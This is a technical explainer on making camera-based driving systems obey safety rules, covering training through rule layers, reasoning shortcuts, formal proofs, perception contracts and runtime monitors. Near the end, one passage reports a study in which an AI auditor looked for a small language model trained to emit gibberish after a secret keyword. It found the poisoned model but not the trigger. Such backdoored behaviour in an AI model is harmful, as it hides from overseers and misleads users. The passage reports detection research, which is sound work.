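A projection layer removes only part of the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the corrected output. If the raw output y already satisfies the limit c·y ≤ b, the network receives g unchanged. If the layer had to correct y, the network receives

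g − c (c·g) / ‖c‖²

The subtracted part is perpendicular to the limit. It disappears because moving y slightly further past the limit, or slightly back toward it, doesn't change the corrected output.

In an earlier example, a layer corrected speeds of 15 and 4 to 12.5 and 6.5 because the rule allowed a difference of at most 6. Suppose the right speeds are 10 and 5, and the loss is half the squared error. Then g is (2.5, 1.5) and the network receives (2, 2), so training lowers both raw speeds equally. It stops at 13 and 2, which the layer corrects to 10.5 and 4.5. The right speeds satisfy the limit, but training on this example alone cannot reach them because it never reduces the difference of 11 between the raw speeds.

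When the network outputs a single speed and the rule caps it, the gradient for that output is zero whenever it exceeds the limit. For example, if the network outputs 18 metres per second, the limit is 16.2 and the right speed is 12, lowering the output to 17.9 still gives a final speed of 16.2, so the error doesn't change. If the limit depends on an estimated distance, training can still lower the final speed by making the network underestimate that distance. The designer can prevent this by treating the distance as a constant in the gradient calculation.

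### Five ways to train anyway

The simplest method is to leave the module, R, out of training. Training minimises ℓ(o, o′) as usual, and the car uses R(o′) in operation. This requires correct labels for the symbols themselves. The loss also doesn't depend on what the rule does with each symbol. If the rule treats amber as red, confusing the two is harmless, but the loss may penalise it as heavily as confusing red with green.

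A second method trains with a smooth version of the rule and uses the hard one in operation. For the threshold, the smooth version can be

s = sigmoid((p − 0.5) / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. With τ = 0.1 and p = 30%, s is 12% and rises by about one percentage point for each point added to p. With τ = 0.01 the curve is close to the real threshold, but its slope at 30% is practically zero again. The designer therefore has to accept either a weak gradient or a difference between training and operation. Smooth logic has a further weakness, according to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*: logically equivalent rules can turn into different formulas. For example, "A and A" means the same as "A", but if "and" multiplies truth values, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

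Straight-through training uses the hard threshold to compute the output and pretends that its slope is 1 when computing the gradient:

s = 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0; in the gradient, ds/dp = 1

In the example, the error now raises p from 30%. Once p passes 50%, the output is right and p stops rising. The network may end up giving red only 51%, so a slightly different image could produce "go". The invented slope also differs from the slope of the real loss, so following it can make the loss worse when several symbols interact.

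The fourth method adds up the probabilities of all symbol combinations that lead to the right action under the rule:

P(action) = Σ P(combination), over the combinations for which the rule gives that action

Suppose the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network gives them probabilities of 90% and 20%. If the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 92%. This changes smoothly with both inputs, so it has a useful gradient. However, each additional yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of combinations in the sum. Software can often compress the sum by exploiting its structure, but in the worst case it is still too large. Marconato and colleagues explain that the same sum can also serve as a penalty, −log P(action), that the designer drops after training. The network then runs faster but loses the guarantee.

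Finally, reinforcement learning treats the module as a black box. The network draws an output at random from its probabilities, a checker gives it a score R, and training follows the average of

R × ∇ log P(output)

which makes outputs with high scores more likely. The checker can be any program, including a driving simulator. Its score is a noisy signal, though, and rare failures hardly appear in it. If a dangerous output occurs once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 100 has only about a 1% chance of containing it.

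### Training against a program and a simulator

*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) combines the last two ideas for programs that contain both a network and handwritten branches. In its example, x lies between −5 and 5, and the network computes y from x. The program outputs x + 10 if y ≤ 1 and x − 5 otherwise. The output must not exceed 1, so the first branch is always unsafe and the second is always safe.

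Their method follows whole ranges of values instead of single inputs. If y can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, three quarters of that range leads to the unsafe branch, so the method gives this branch a probability of 75%. Shifting the range to between −1 and 3 lowers the probability to 50%. The branch itself is still a hard jump, but its probability changes smoothly, and that provides a gradient. The full gradient has two parts:

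average of ∇U + average of U × ∇ log P(path)

where U measures how unsafe a path through the program is. The first part makes each path safer, and the second makes unsafe paths less likely.

Yang and Chaudhuri tested five small program types, each with three sizes of network. An extended version of an earlier method, DIFFAI, produced no provably safe paths in 11 of the 15 cases. Their own method made at least 70% of the paths provably safe in every case. In a racing task with two vehicles, the training data came from a planner that accounted for walls but not for the other vehicle. The networks could therefore learn to avoid each other only from the safety loss, however much data they had.

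The method samples paths and can miss a rare unsafe one, so a low training loss does not prove safety. Yang and Chaudhuri used a separate, complete analysis to prove it. They also found that dividing the inputs into very small ranges can stop the learning, because each range then follows only one branch and the gradient between branches disappears again.

Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an object detector with scores from the CARLA simulator. A handwritten controller drove using the detector's output, and the simulator scored each drive against four rules covering collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress. Under stated assumptions, the controller breaks none of these rules when it receives the true scene, so violations indicate perception errors. When a wrong detection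 led to a violation, training replaced it with the correct detection, which required correct labels, and weighted this correction by the violation score.

Fan and colleagues trained their network in clear weather and tested it on a new map. Objects were "relevant" if the rules took them into account, that is, if they were ahead of the car in its lane.

| Training signal | Violation score, clear | Violation score, fog | Accuracy on relevant objects, fog | Accuracy on other objects, fog |
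|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 105.6 | 479.3 | 25% | 5% |
| Rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 | 63% | 40% |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 69% | 60% |

In clear weather, training with the rules raised accuracy on relevant objects from 54% to 84% but lowered it on other objects from 66% to 58%. That is a sensible trade if the rules cover everything that matters. The total scores are harder to interpret because they add squared speeds to distances and accelerations, and Fan and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs. The rules applied only during training, so they were a soft constraint, and the collision score never reached zero.

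### Learning a table and then making it exact

Smooth training can produce an exact rule if the designer makes the result discrete. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that move across a grid and read and write one symbol at a time. The training data showed what an expert program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

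In one version, the network stores its transition table as probabilities, much like DeepDFA. Training then adds a penalty for every set of probabilities in the table:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_n²)

The softmax row from the earlier example, [0.21 0.21 0.58], has a penalty of 0.58, while [0 0 1] has none. Gradually increasing the weight of this penalty pushes each row towards a single 1. The designer then sets the largest probability in each row to 1 and the others to 0, which gives an ordinary state machine. For networks without such a table, Papazov and colleagues group similar internal states and treat each group as one state of the machine.

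Even before this conversion, several networks that had learned addition from numbers of at most three digits added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, in up to about 50 million steps. But correct answers on examples could not prove that the rule was exact. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty state machines that matched the expert on every addition within the training lengths but stopped too early on longer ones. They also proved that no general procedure can calculate how long the test inputs must be to rule out such errors.

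They therefore compared the extracted machines with the expert algorithms directly. Eight proofs, written by GPT-6 Astra and checked by the researchers, show that extracted machines for addition, multiplication and running other programs are correct for inputs of any length. The guarantee extends to the original networks only under further assumptions. For the version with probabilities, the right action's score must exceed every other action's score by more than ε + 2ρ, where ε is the largest distance between the network's internal state and the exact one, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. Tests support these assumptions but don't prove them, so the extracted machine is safer to deploy.

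The networks received exact symbols instead of images, and the version with probabilities failed to learn decimal arithmetic. The proofs also required a known correct algorithm. A designer who already has the traffic-light table can write it directly into the weights. Extraction is more useful when experts can demonstrate a rule but have not written it down, because engineers can at least inspect a machine with a few dozen states.

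### Right actions from wrong symbols

Training through a rule could save a great deal of labelling. NEUPRO, the method in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, learns symbols mainly from labels that state whether a scene obeys a rule. An existing detector finds the objects, and a small network gives each statement about them a truth value. If "the robot is holding scissors" has a value of 0.9 and "the scissors are close to a person" has 0.8, the method multiplies them and gets 0.72 for "unsafe". To check whether any of several objects makes the scene unsafe, it uses a smooth version of the maximum:

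γ log(e^(x₁/γ) + … + e^(x_n/γ))

This formula is only approximate. With γ = 0.1, ten objects that each have a value of exactly 0 give a result of 0.23.

On seven tasks with photographs of a real robot, NEUPRO classified safety correctly in 92% to 100% of cases. Ordinary classifiers, trained separately for each task, scored 79% to 98%. A single NEUPRO model for all the tasks scored 92%, compared with 55% for the best vision-language model tested. If the detector misses an object, NEUPRO cannot take it into account. The test of individual statements, such as "close to a person", used only five images for each, which is too few to establish that the model's output for a statement matches the statement's meaning.

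The doubt is justified because a network can get every rule-level label right while predicting the wrong symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. For example, a network might be given the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" and trained only on whether the car should stop. The table shows three networks that predict this equally well.

| Scene | Correct network | Network that swaps the symbols | Network that reports only "red" | Action of all three |
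|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | – | Go |
| Red light | Red | Pedestrian | Red | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red | Red | Stop |
| Both | Red, pedestrian | Red, pedestrian | Red | Stop |

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency. If the only thing ahead is a pedestrian, both faulty networks output "red light", and the ambulance drives on.

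Three combinations of symbols lead to "stop", and the network can output any of them in each of the three stopping scenes. That gives 3³ = 27 ways to get every action right, of which 26 are shortcuts. More data of the same kind does not help, because the four scenes already cover every case.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) identify four factors that determine whether shortcuts exist: the rule, the combinations that occur in the training scenes, the training objective and the freedom that the design gives the network. They tested the last factor on a task where the label recorded whether three bits contained an odd number of ones. With each of three training methods, all 30 successful networks had learned a shortcut. None had when the design forced the networks to determine each bit separately. In the driving example, one network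 could receive only the traffic light and another only the road, although something would first have to locate the traffic light. The pedestrian could then not affect the symbol "red", and all 26 shortcuts would disappear.

Shortcuts also appeared in real driving images. Marconato and colleagues used a dataset with 21 symbols, such as "road clear", and four actions. A fixed rule layer derived the actions by adding up symbol probabilities. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

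| Training labels | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Symbols | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The network with the best actions had by far the worst symbols, even though the layer guaranteed that the actions always obeyed the rules.

Designers can look for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many a task allows, and a procedure by Takemura and colleagues checks whether there are any. After training, the most reliable test compares the network's symbols with human labels on a test set. A simpler measure, "collapse", is the share of possible combinations that the network never outputs. In the four scenes, collapse is 50% for the network that outputs only "red" but zero for the one that swaps the symbols, so this measure doesn't detect the swap. Without symbol labels, engineers can train several networks and compare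 their symbols. If networks with equally good actions produce different symbols, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching symbols don't rule out a shortcut, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, though in the worst case people would have to label every combination. Another is to add a rule, such as that red and green cannot occur together. A network that reports a pedestrian as "red" then breaks this rule whenever a pedestrian appears at a green light. A third is to train on several tasks at once. If every scene also appears with the ambulance rule, "stop only for pedestrians", only three of the 26 shortcuts remain. These confuse "pedestrian" with "red and pedestrian", which makes no difference under either rule.

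Recent work tries to reduce the labelling. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gives the network a few labelled examples of each symbol and trains it to match new images to the most similar examples. It reports significantly better symbols on the same driving dataset, but Marconato and colleagues' overview does not count either this method or full symbol labels as removing every shortcut on that dataset. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) puts rules and constraints into a single matrix and finds that how the logic is connected to the network strongly affects whether shortcuts appear.

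It makes sense to label the colours of traffic lights, because people can do this quickly and reliably. Shortcuts are more of a risk for symbols that are hard to label, such as "an ambulance needs room".

### Whether the network comes to rely on the correction

The projection example suggests that a network could come to rely on a correcting module. Training ended with raw speeds of 13 and 2, which break the limit, and no gradient remained to change them, so the car would be safe only while the projection layer worked.

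Experiments on training with a correction layer have had mixed results. In Brosowsky's car-following test, training with a projection layer gave worse distance-keeping than clipping the output after the network, perhaps because of the missing gradient. Leino and colleagues saw no clear benefit from a simple attempt to train with their self-correcting layer. On ROAD-R, training with a CCN+ layer raised accuracy. All three experiments measured the corrected output, so they don't show whether the raw output got worse.

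The driving dataset with 21 symbols provides better evidence, because Marconato and colleagues measured both the inputs and the outputs of the rule layer. The network predicted the symbols poorly when it received feedback only through the layer. When it also received symbol labels, it predicted them about as well as a network trained on symbol labels alone (60.5 and 60.3). This suggests that the lack of direct feedback caused the poor predictions, rather than the layer itself.

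A designer can therefore keep a second loss on the raw output:

ℓ(o, R(o′)) + μ ℓ(o, o′)

where μ sets its weight. In the projection example, the second term pulls the raw speeds towards 10 and 5, including the part of the error that the layer hides. Engineers should also switch the module off in testing and count how often the raw output breaks the rule. A rising count would show that the network depends more on the module, which matters if the module can abstain or fail.

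## Proving a property of the whole system

Tests cannot prove that a car will never run a red light. A proof would have to show that the module implements the rule, that the perception model outputs correct symbols, and that a car following the module's output stays safe despite delays, wind and sensor errors. Engineers can already prove the first of these. But nobody can prove that a camera network always outputs correct symbols, so a proof about the whole car has to assume or measure how wrong the network can be.

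### Checking the module against the rule

When a compiler produces the module's weights, one proof about the compiler covers every program it accepts. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for Cajal, a small programming language with true-or-false values, conditions and functions. Cajal's compiler turns "true" into the vector [1 0], "false" into [0 1] and every function into a matrix. According to the theorem, the compiled neurons output the vector for "true" if the program's result is "true", and only then. The same holds for "false". Without the "only then" condition, a useless compiler that turned "true" and "false" into the same vector would count as correct.

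The theorem covers only inputs that the compiler could have produced, but a learned network might supply [1.3 4.7], which represents neither "true" nor "false". Cajal also blends the two branches of a condition so that gradients can pass through it. Suppose a rule outputs 0 metres per second if the light is red and 13.4 otherwise, and a learned network supplies [0.7 0.3] for "red". The result is 0.3 × 13.4, or about 4 metres per second, which is not the output of either branch. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues therefore rely on experiments once learned neurons are attached. They found that networks with compiled parts learned faster, which is useful but is not evidence of safety. For the theorem to apply, a designer has to convert the network's probabilities into definite symbols before the module receives them.

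When a language model writes the weights, there is no compiler to prove correct, so each network needs its own proof. *Spec2Weights* attempts this for 15 small networks, including an eight-bit calculator, a Sudoku checker and a test for valid card numbers. The proofs depend on a condition that rules out rounding errors. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum add up to at most 2²⁴ times the finest fraction in use, 32-bit arithmetic computes the sum exactly, whatever order the chip adds them in.

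Under this condition, testing every possible input proves the property. Checking all 327,680 of the calculator's possible inputs took 4.5 seconds. There are 10¹⁶ possible card numbers, too many to try, but the network's internal sums can reach only 145 states as it reads the digits. A network that finds genes in DNA has just three reachable states, so checking every transition between them covers sequences of any length. The same method would work for the traffic-light machine, which has three states and four symbols.

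Twelve of the 15 networks were exact for every input in their stated range. One of these, which calculates the day of the week, first needed a correction because a wrong constant had put every date off by one day. A tax network stayed within $1.90 of the right amount. The other two, which decode noisy signals and detect motion, have no exact answer to check against.

The proofs also found errors that tests missed. A network for shortest paths passed every test on maps with up to 200 points, but the proof shows that it fails for any distance above 4,096. In another experiment, *Spec2Weights* changed single weights in the networks. Tests with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact, while the proofs detected all of them.

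Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote networks for 30 new specifications, and 25 were provably exact on the first attempt. The other five calculated taxes and were up to 11 cents off at whole-dollar incomes. Claude passed all 30 if tax errors of up to $1 are acceptable. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, passed 23, or 25 when it had more time to think and could run its code.

The proof does not show that the specification is right. It would also succeed for the faulty red-light formula that forbids a car from being in the junction when the light changes.

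### Why there is no specification of a pedestrian

To prove that a network reports every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector. Similarly, Hsieh, Li and colleagues say in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that it is hard to define a lane by pixel brightness but easy to state that the car must stay in it.

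One alternative is to model the camera mathematically, so that an object's position determines the image. The largest images Hsieh and colleagues had seen in a proof using such a model were 16 by 16 pixels, in black and white. Street scenes also contain weather, clothing and reflections, and no complete model of these exists.

Network verifiers usually check local robustness instead. For a given image x₀, they try to prove that

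if every pixel of x differs from x₀ by at most ε, then N(x) differs from N(x₀) by at most δ

where N is the network. This needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it also doesn't show that the output is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in x₀, a proof of robustness can show that it misses the same pedestrian in every similar image.

Even this property can be hard to prove. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the centre of a Lego road for a small robot car. They reduced the images to 112 by 112 greyscale pixels to make verification easier. One leading verifier was unsuitable for networks that output numbers. Of four others, one reached no conclusion, two did not support the network's layers and one stopped with an error.

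A sixth tool did calculate bounds. When the normalised pixel values could change by 0.001, it placed the road's centre between pixels 9 and 107 horizontally. With changes of 0.01, the range covered the whole image. Adding a robustness penalty during training made the network satisfy the property much more often in tests, but did not narrow the bounds. Wide bounds show that the tool could not rule out such large shifts in the output, not that they actually occur. Bukhari and colleagues add that such proofs apply to images near those in the dataset, so they give no real guarantee for new images.

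### The embedding gap

A proof about the whole car must combine facts about the network with facts about how the car moves. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, explain that different tools handle the two kinds of fact. In an interactive theorem prover, a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. Such provers suit arguments about motion over time, but the largest network verified entirely in one has only a few hundred neurons. Automatic network verifiers can handle up to millions of neurons but cannot reason about the surrounding program.

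The tools also use different quantities. The theorem prover works with metres and speeds, while the network receives rescaled numbers without units. Let e convert real quantities into the network's inputs, let u convert its outputs back, and let s be the rest of the system. To prove that the system with network f has a safety property Ψ, Daggitt and colleagues divide the argument into three statements:

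- Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)): any controller h that meets condition Φ, stated in real units, keeps the system safe.
- Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e): any network g that meets condition Ξ, stated in the network's own numbers, meets Φ once the conversions are added.
- Ξ(f): the trained network meets Ξ.

A theorem prover can handle the statement about the system, and a verifier can handle the statement about the trained network. Neither is suited to the statement that connects them, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. In practice, engineers write the condition separately for training, verification and the final proof, and they rely only on their own judgement that the three versions agree. With the Vehicle tool, they write it once in real-world units, and a compiler produces all three versions.

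### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a car driving along a straight road 6 metres wide. At each time step, the crosswind changes by at most 1 and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. A small network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

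1. State a condition for the controller. A car that has moved from y to x will move on to 2x − y if nothing changes, so c should roughly cancel that. The condition is |c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre.

2. Prove that the condition is sufficient. Combining it with the equations of motion gives

   next position = w + r − 2ε + ε′

   where w is the latest change in the wind, r is c + 2x − y, and ε and ε′ are the current and previous sensor errors. The distance from the centre is therefore less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 metres, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, and the condition applies again. The theorem prover Agda checks the argument for any number of steps.

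3. Convert the condition into the network's numbers. The network receives (x + 4)/8 instead of x, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings, the condition becomes 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c < 5.25. Vehicle does this conversion automatically.

4. Check the trained network. A verifier called Marabou searches for permitted readings that make the expression at most 2.75 or at least 5.25. If there are none, the network meets the condition.

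5. Return the result to Agda. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if someone retrains the network.

Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first complete proof of its kind to combine both types of tool, though they call the example a toy. The Agda proof depends on Vehicle's report that the network passed being correct. It also assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, although real chips round their results.

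For a car with a camera, the assumption about the sensor is the greater weakness. If the sensor's error could reach 0.3 metres, the bound would rise to 3.15 metres and the proof would fail. Someone still has to show that the error stays below 0.25 metres.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how much perception error the controller can tolerate by giving a set M(x) of acceptable perception outputs for every true state x. The car is safe if two conditions hold. Conformance requires the perception model's output to be in M(x) in every permitted environment. Correctness requires the car to stay safe whichever output in M(x) the controller receives.

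At the traffic light, the contract could be that the estimated distance is never more than 5 metres too long. Correctness is easy to prove if the module subtracts 5 metres from every estimate, but only data can show whether the network meets the contract.

Hsieh and colleagues built contracts for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane with LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells. For each cell, a program fitted a formula to LaneNet's typical output. It then calculated how far the output could deviate from the formula before the car's tracking error would increase, which made the contracts correct by construction.

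To measure conformance, they tested at least 300 images per cell. At the smallest cell size, more than 90% of outputs conformed in several cells. Conformance was poor near the middle of the lane, because a car that is already centred can hardly avoid increasing its error. This problem disappeared when the contract required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, but conformance remained poor in the truly dangerous states.

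The measured share p̂ can differ from the true share p. With n random images, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 6.2 percentage points, so a measured rate of 95% guarantees only that the true rate is at least 88.8%. A margin of 0.1 points at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 million images per cell. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading p as the probability that the car is safe. Their images came evenly from all simulated positions and conditions, while a real car encounters some far more often than others. The safety proof also requires every output on a drive to conform, not just 90% of them.

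A contract may hold only in some conditions. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a method that narrows the range of conditions until either the proof succeeds or the method finds a case that breaks the requirement. They applied it to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres away and to a drone that flies through gates. For both, they found conditions in which they could prove safety using the contract, and they also identified dangerous conditions, such as a low sun during landing. They still estimated conformance to the contract statistically.

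During a drive, the car doesn't know the true state, so it cannot look up M(x). In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract to work out which true states could have produced the network's output, then control the car as if the most dangerous of them were real. With the 5-metre contract, the car would treat an estimate of 30 metres as 25.

Miao and colleagues learned the possible states from data and tested the method on simulated cars following another vehicle in various weather conditions. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to contracts that did not fully match the network's behaviour.

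### Building a controller from measured error rates

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present DeepDECS, which is designed to measure how often a classifier is wrong and then search for a controller that copes with those errors, without requiring them to stay within a limit.

In Calinescu and colleagues' main example, a simulated robot travelling between two points may meet another moving robot. A network uses the other robot's position and motion to predict whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller chooses whether to wait. The researchers tested the network on 49,000 cases and separated predictions with a calibrated confidence of at least 80% from the rest.

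| Network's confidence | Collision courses missed | False alarms on safe courses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Below 80% | 11.2% | 49.6% |

The controller can therefore give more weight to a confident warning than to an uncertain one. DeepDECS puts the error rates into a Markov model, which lists the system's states and the probability of moving from one to another. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the results of different waiting strategies.

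In a simplified calculation, another robot is nearby 80% of the time and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases, so a robot that never waits collides 20% of the time. A robot that waits and looks again after every warning collides less often. Over all 49,000 cases, the network misses 9.5% of collision courses and raises a false alarm on 22.4% of safe ones. Each look leads to a collision with probability 0.2 × 9.5% = 1.9% and to a safe departure with probability 20% + 0.6 × 77.6% = 66.6%. Otherwise the robot looks again, so its overall chance of a collision is 1.9/(1.9 + 66.6), or 2.8%.

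At least 90% of journeys had to be free of collisions, so a controller could ignore some warnings to save time. DeepDECS produced a range of controllers that met this requirement with different trade-offs between safety and speed. Using the network's confidence improved these trade-offs, and adding a local robustness check improved them slightly more.

In another case study, a network estimated whether the driver of a partly automated car was attentive, and the controller chose between visual, acoustic and vibrating alerts. The network's data came from people in a driving simulator. DeepDECS found controllers that kept both the risk and the nuisance to the driver below set limits over 45 minutes. When Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers as if the network were always right, none met both limits even in the design calculations, and the actual results differed from the calculated ones.

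The model checker's calculation is exact for the Markov model, but the model's probabilities are estimates. The model also assumes that errors at successive looks are independent. If they are not, the true risk may differ from 2.8%.

Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the test data represents the conditions in which the system will operate. Their example is a camera system that was trained in summer and then has to work in snow. A manufacturer would have to measure the error rates again in winter and, if they had changed, search for a new controller.

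## The rule inside the network or in a separate monitor

Every exact rule described so far could also run as ordinary code beside the network, in a runtime monitor. For the speed rule, one line of Python is enough:

`v = min(v, sqrt(2 * a * max(0, d)))`

Given the same v, a and d, this line and an exact module compute the same speed, so they offer the same conditional guarantee. Putting the rule inside the network therefore needs some other justification.

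### The case for embedding, and the reply

Most researchers who compile programs into weights work with language models. To compute an exact sum, an ordinary language model writes a line of code, then pauses while another program runs it and inserts the answer. Tzamos objects that the model then receives the result without the steps behind it. With an interpreter in its weights, the model runs the program itself, and every step appears in its output.

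The argument that embedding a rule avoids interrupting the network is weaker for a perception model. The model produces one complete description per frame, so a rule about that description can run after the last layer without interrupting it. Embedding the rule avoids an interruption only if later learned layers need its result, for example if the state "waiting" helps the network interpret the next image.

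Embedding the rule in the network has no speed advantage either. One step of the traffic-light machine is a lookup in a 12-entry table, which takes an ordinary processor far less than a millisecond, while a video frame lasts 33 milliseconds. Tzamos's interpreter took almost three minutes to solve a famously hard Sudoku that an ordinary program usually solves in under a second.

The other main argument is that a compiled rule is stored in the network's own file, so it can run even on computers that accept no additional code. *Loom* fits a processor into a 7.4-megabyte file that runs in a web browser. Sah adds that letting a model start other programs may give attackers another way into computers cut off from the internet. *Spec2Weights* suggests written networks for fixed-function chips and for models that mix learned and exact parts.

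A car rarely fits these descriptions, because it already has computers that run ordinary code for its brakes and steering. The security concern is also about code that a model writes at run time, whereas engineers write and test a monitor in advance. Even *Spec2Weights* calls the ordinary program simpler for a rule that stands alone.

A rule embedded in a network may still need ordinary code beside it. Most networks in *Spec2Weights* need a separate check that the input is valid. The network for days of the week, for instance, needs a program that rejects dates that don't exist. In a few networks, one extra ReLU can perform this check.

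The faster and smaller versions of embedded programs also closely resemble code running beside a network. *Loom* includes an ordinary interpreter that gives the same results as the network on every tested program, and interactive applications use it because it is faster. Sah saved more than 40% of the memory by storing the arithmetic circuits in a separate block next to the language model's weights instead of merging the two.

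### Programs that outscored networks

Goworek and colleagues compared the two forms of a rule in their November 2026 replication of weight-space programming, the method in which a language model writes a network's weights directly. They asked language models to write a strategy for a small version of Breakout, once as a Python program and once as network weights.

| Language model | Score of its programs | Score of its networks |
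|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 580 | about 31 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 129 | below 5 |

GPT-6 Astra did best at writing weights, but across the games its networks reached only half to two-thirds of its programs' scores. Every model's programs beat its networks, and Goworek and colleagues conclude that code is still the better way to express a strategy. They did the work in three days with few runs per task, so the exact scores are uncertain. For the three models in the table, though, the gaps between programs and networks are too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

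In the replication, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated Astra's Breakout network back into Python from its weights, without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. An engineer could therefore audit a written network by reading such a translation, but a monitor is written in Python from the start.

Learned weights are much harder to audit. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in seven of ten when it came afterwards. It never found the keyword or worked out what the model would do. A perception model with a compiled rule contains both compiled and learned weights, so an auditor might be able to read the rule but not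 the layers that supply its symbols.

### Changing a rule, fine-tuning and training

If a country starts to allow right turns on red after a full stop, an engineer with a separate monitor edits a few lines, tests them and sends the cars a small update. If the rule is compiled into the network's weights, the engineer has to recompile it, insert it and retest the whole model, because the file that performs perception has changed too. Updating a code module at the end of the network takes an amount of work between these two, since the engineer can replace the module without changing the learned layers.

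Fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new examples, can damage a compiled rule because it changes every weight that engineers don't freeze. In the traffic-light machine, the matrix for "no visible light" keeps a waiting car in "waiting" with the row [0 0 1]. If fine-tuning changes this row to [0.01 0 0.99], one percent of the remaining "waiting" moves to "driving" in each frame. After a lorry has hidden the light for two seconds, the state is 45% "driving". Engineers can prevent this by freezing the module's weights and comparing them with the originals after each update.

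Freezing the rule module does not protect its input. If a rule reads a value from an inner layer, fine-tuning earlier layers can change what that value means. This is less of a risk for a monitor that reads a labelled output such as "red", because engineers can test that output against labelled images after every update. But fine-tuning can still cause the monitor to receive more wrong labels.

A rule inside the network helps most during training. Sheneman learned unknown constants from noisy data by passing gradients through fixed, compiled formulas. For 13 of 15 physics equations, the learned constants were within 1% of the true values, and ten examples could be enough. A car manufacturer could use the same method to estimate a braking rate from recorded stops while keeping the stopping formula fixed. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues also found networks with compiled parts easier to debug.

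A designer can still get these benefits by training the network with the rule embedded and then running the rule as ordinary code in the finished car. The two versions must agree, which is easy to test when the rule is a small table or a short formula.

### When both designs receive the same wrong symbol

A monitor on its own computer can handle some faults that would disable an embedded rule. If the chip that runs the network stops, an embedded rule stops too, but the monitor can detect that no new output has arrived and start braking. It can also reject an output of "not a number", or one computed from an image that is several seconds old.

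A monitor that relies on the network's symbols does not protect against a wrong symbol. In the earlier example, the network missed the red light on 50 of every 10,000 approaches. An embedded rule that receives "not red" lets the car go, and so does a monitor that receives the same symbol, so running the rule in both places would not prevent any of those 50 errors. This is a shared failure, in which one error causes both the main system and its safety check to fail.

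A separate sensor path can reduce the number of missed red lights. Suppose the main network misses 0.5% of red lights, a second camera with its own detector misses 1%, and the car stops if either one reports red. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.5 of every 10,000 red lights. If low sun blinds both cameras in a tenth of the cases where the main network fails, both miss about 5.5, eleven times as many. Shared errors therefore matter far more in this example than the second detector's accuracy. The second path also adds unnecessary stops, because the car stops when either detector reports a false red.

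The best second sensor depends on the rule. Lidar measures distance directly, so it can correct a camera network that overestimates the distance to a stopped lorry, but it cannot distinguish a red light from a green one. A separate check on the colour needs another camera or, where the traffic light broadcasts its state, a radio receiver.

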